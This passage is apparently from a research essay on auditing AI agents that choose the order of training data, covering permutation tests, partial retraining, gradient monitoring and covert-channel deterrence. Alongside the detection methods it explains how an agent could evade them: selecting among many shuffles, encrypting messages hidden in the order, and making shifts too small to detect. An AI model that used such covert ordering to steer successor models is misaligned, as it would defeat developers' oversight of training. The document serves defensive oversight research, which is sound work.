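Passing such a test is weak evidence that an order is harmless. Suppose an agent shuffles the batches at random, then moves the ten with the most code to the end. This changes the count by only about 5,000 pairs, less than one standard deviation. The chance that a random shuffle would put those ten batches in the last ten places is about 1 in 2.6 × 10²³, so an auditor who had named them in advance would have no doubt that the order had been altered. But every order puts some ten batches last, so an auditor with no reason to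 suspect these ten learns nothing from finding them there.

An agent could also generate a million random shuffles and choose which one to submit. A test that flags 5 percent of honest shuffles would flag about 5 percent of shuffles chosen this way, unless it happened to measure something related to the agent's choice. If the agent encrypts a message before encoding it in the order, the result looks random to anyone without the key. Gligor warns that audit records in general may reveal that somebody used a channel but not what information passed through it.

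Testing each epoch separately for randomness would also miss LeDoux's fixed random shuffle. The order would pass in any single epoch, yet repeating it hundreds of times determined whether the model learned to add or only memorised. An auditor would have to compare the epochs with one another, which in this case would reveal the repetition immediately.

### The permutation test

Retraining lets the auditor measure the order's effect on behaviour directly. The auditor goes back to a checkpoint saved before the agent's batches and trains m copies from it. Each copy uses the same batches in a new random order, and everything else stays the same. The auditor then gives the original model and the copies the same score, such as the percentage of test questions on which a model shows the disposition. If T₀ is the original's score and T₁ to Tₘ are the copies' scores, the p-value is

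p = (1 + number of copies with Tᵢ ≥ T₀) / (m + 1)

If the original order was also random, nothing distinguishes it from the copies, so it is equally likely to hold any of the m + 1 places in the ranking and has a 1/(m + 1) chance of coming first. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove this guarantee for their test of whether one model descends from another, and the same reasoning applies here. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's size or the distribution of the scores.

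With m copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so the auditor needs at least 19 copies to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. The guarantee also requires that the runs differ only in order. If the copies run on newer machines or different software, the auditor should also retrain the original order in the same setup.

Developers who use only a few reshuffled copies and a formula can get a p-value that is far too small. In the test on OLMo 2 models, Kuditipudi and colleagues had only two reshuffled copies to compare with each model, so an exact test could not have given a p-value below 1/3. They instead measured how many standard deviations the model's score lay above the copies' average and assumed a normal distribution, which gave the median p-value of 0.0014 for the larger models. But two copies give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normal, allowing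 for that uncertainty raises 0.0014 to about 0.12.

A low p-value does not show that the agent intended to send a signal, since an order chosen only to speed up file loading could give the same result.

### Repeating only the end of a run

Repeating only the last 10 percent of a pretraining run 19 times would take nearly as much compute as two full runs, and repeating the last 1 percent 19 times would take about a fifth of one. If the agent's 1,000 batches came at the end of a run like the smaller Olmo 3 model's, the 19 copies would need 76 billion tokens in total, or about 1.3 percent of the tokens used in pretraining. If the batches came halfway through, the auditor would also have to repeat everything after them.

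Kuditipudi and colleagues tested partial retraining on models with 3 million weights, trained on short stories. Repeating the last 2 percent of training was enough to recognise the original model from 320 tokens of its writing, with an approximate p-value below 0.001. The test lost its power after they fine-tuned the original on new stories equal to about 1 percent of its training data. An auditor should therefore test the model before further training where possible. Recognising a model's writing is easier than showing that the model has a particular disposition.

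Partial retraining cannot detect anything that happened before the checkpoint, because the original and all the copies share it. In LeDoux's Stride run, frequency 101 was already the strongest by epoch 3 of 487. An auditor who reshuffled the last 10 percent of that run would probably find the same frequency in every copy and conclude that the order had no effect. Because different features may form at different times, no single part of a run is certain to contain the influence. The end is still a sensible place to start, and checking it takes the least compute.

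### Small shifts and unknown behaviours

The permutation test controls false alarms but can easily miss a real effect. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the agent's order raises the original's score by one standard deviation. The original beats all 19 copies only about 23 percent of the time. This rises to 56 percent for a shift of two standard deviations and 85 percent for three. In the earlier estimate for refusals, changing the order of safety training gave a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, so an agent could shift refusals by two points and usually go undetected.

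How much runs vary depends on what the auditor measures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained three models with 3 billion weights, each with its own starting weights and data order. Their average scores on general tasks were within 0.5 points of one another, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in benchmark scores among models with 1.3 billion weights even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Partial retraining has the advantage of removing that source of variation, because every copy starts from one checkpoint.

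Broad averages can also hide changes in narrow abilities. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a run three times, with different text each time. The average over ten tests stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, while the score on a test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. If different text moves the average so little, an auditor who checks only the average is unlikely to notice a change in the order of the text.

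The auditor must therefore decide which behaviours to measure, which is the hardest part when nobody knows what the agent might want. Testing more behaviours produces more false alarms. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm to 5 percent across 20 behaviours, a simple correction requires a p-value of 0.0025 for each, which takes 399 copies. The auditor can instead combine the 20 scores into one number, such as the largest deviation from the average of all the runs. This needs only 19 copies, but a moderate shift in one behaviour can be hidden by chance variation in the other 19.

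### Watching the gradients

Monitoring during training might avoid the need to retrain. LeDoux's most prominent measurement, the share of the gradient that depends on order, is no use for this because it was slightly higher for ordinary shuffling than for the Stride order. An alarm set at 85 percent would have gone off for the ordinary run but not the Stride run.

Other measurements separated the runs better. One is the cosine similarity between the gradients of successive epochs, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. With fresh shuffles it ranged from −0.21 to 0.50. With the harmful Target order, which sorted the examples by answer, it swung between −0.97 and 0.96 and was negative for about 70 percent of the pairs. LeDoux also compared the gradients of nearby batches. Target differed very strongly from ordinary training and Stride differed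 clearly. The fixed random shuffle was much closer to ordinary training, although it too determined whether the model learned.

LeDoux also measured how much larger the Adam optimiser's steps were than plain gradient steps would have been. The average ratio was 175 for Stride and 246 for the fixed random shuffle, compared with 101 for fresh shuffles and 58 for Target. The higher ratios may partly reflect successful learning, because the ratio rose late in the two successful runs as their gradients shrank. A model that learned well from a random order might therefore have a high ratio too.

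LeDoux does not present any of these measurements as a working detector. The detailed figures come from one run per order, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Ordinary practices such as sorting data by source also make successive gradients more alike.

A signal can also be too narrow to show up in an overall correlation. For example, an order might add a steady push of one unit to a single component of a gradient whose million components each vary randomly by about one unit. After 1,000 steps, an auditor watching that component would notice the push, because it adds up while the random changes mostly cancel. But the push raises the average similarity between successive gradients by only about 0.000001, and chance variation in that average is about 30 times larger. The auditor therefore has to know where to look, which LeDoux says requires knowing the target behaviour in advance.

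### Auditing a channel instead of closing it

Computer security has long accepted auditing for channels that are impractical to remove, as in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. Gligor describes auditing as a deterrent: users can exploit a known channel, but they expect to be caught. This requires an audit that users cannot evade and that does not mistake innocent activity for a signal. Gligor explains that both are hard to achieve because the same system operations serve innocent and covert purposes, and that some timing channels are not practical to audit.

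The conditions are even harder to meet for training order, where the auditor has to detect a change in behaviour, not just the use of an operation. Deterrence also has no effect on accidental influence, and it is unclear whether it would work on an AI agent. An independent shuffle takes so little effort that auditing is a poor substitute for it. Auditing makes more sense for decisions that developers cannot easily randomise, such as the order of stages or the response to a crash.

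The audit also works better against repeated use. Gligor expects a later audit to catch a leak that lasts for hours, but not necessarily one that is over in minutes. Similarly, an agent that orders the data for 20 successors is easier to catch than one that does so once. The auditor could train one reshuffled copy for each successor and count how often the original scores higher. If the orders make no difference, the original will win 15 or more of the 20 comparisons only about 2 percent of the time. If each order shifts the score by one standard deviation, it will win at least 15 about two-thirds of the time, compared with the 23 percent chance of detection from 19 copies of a single run.
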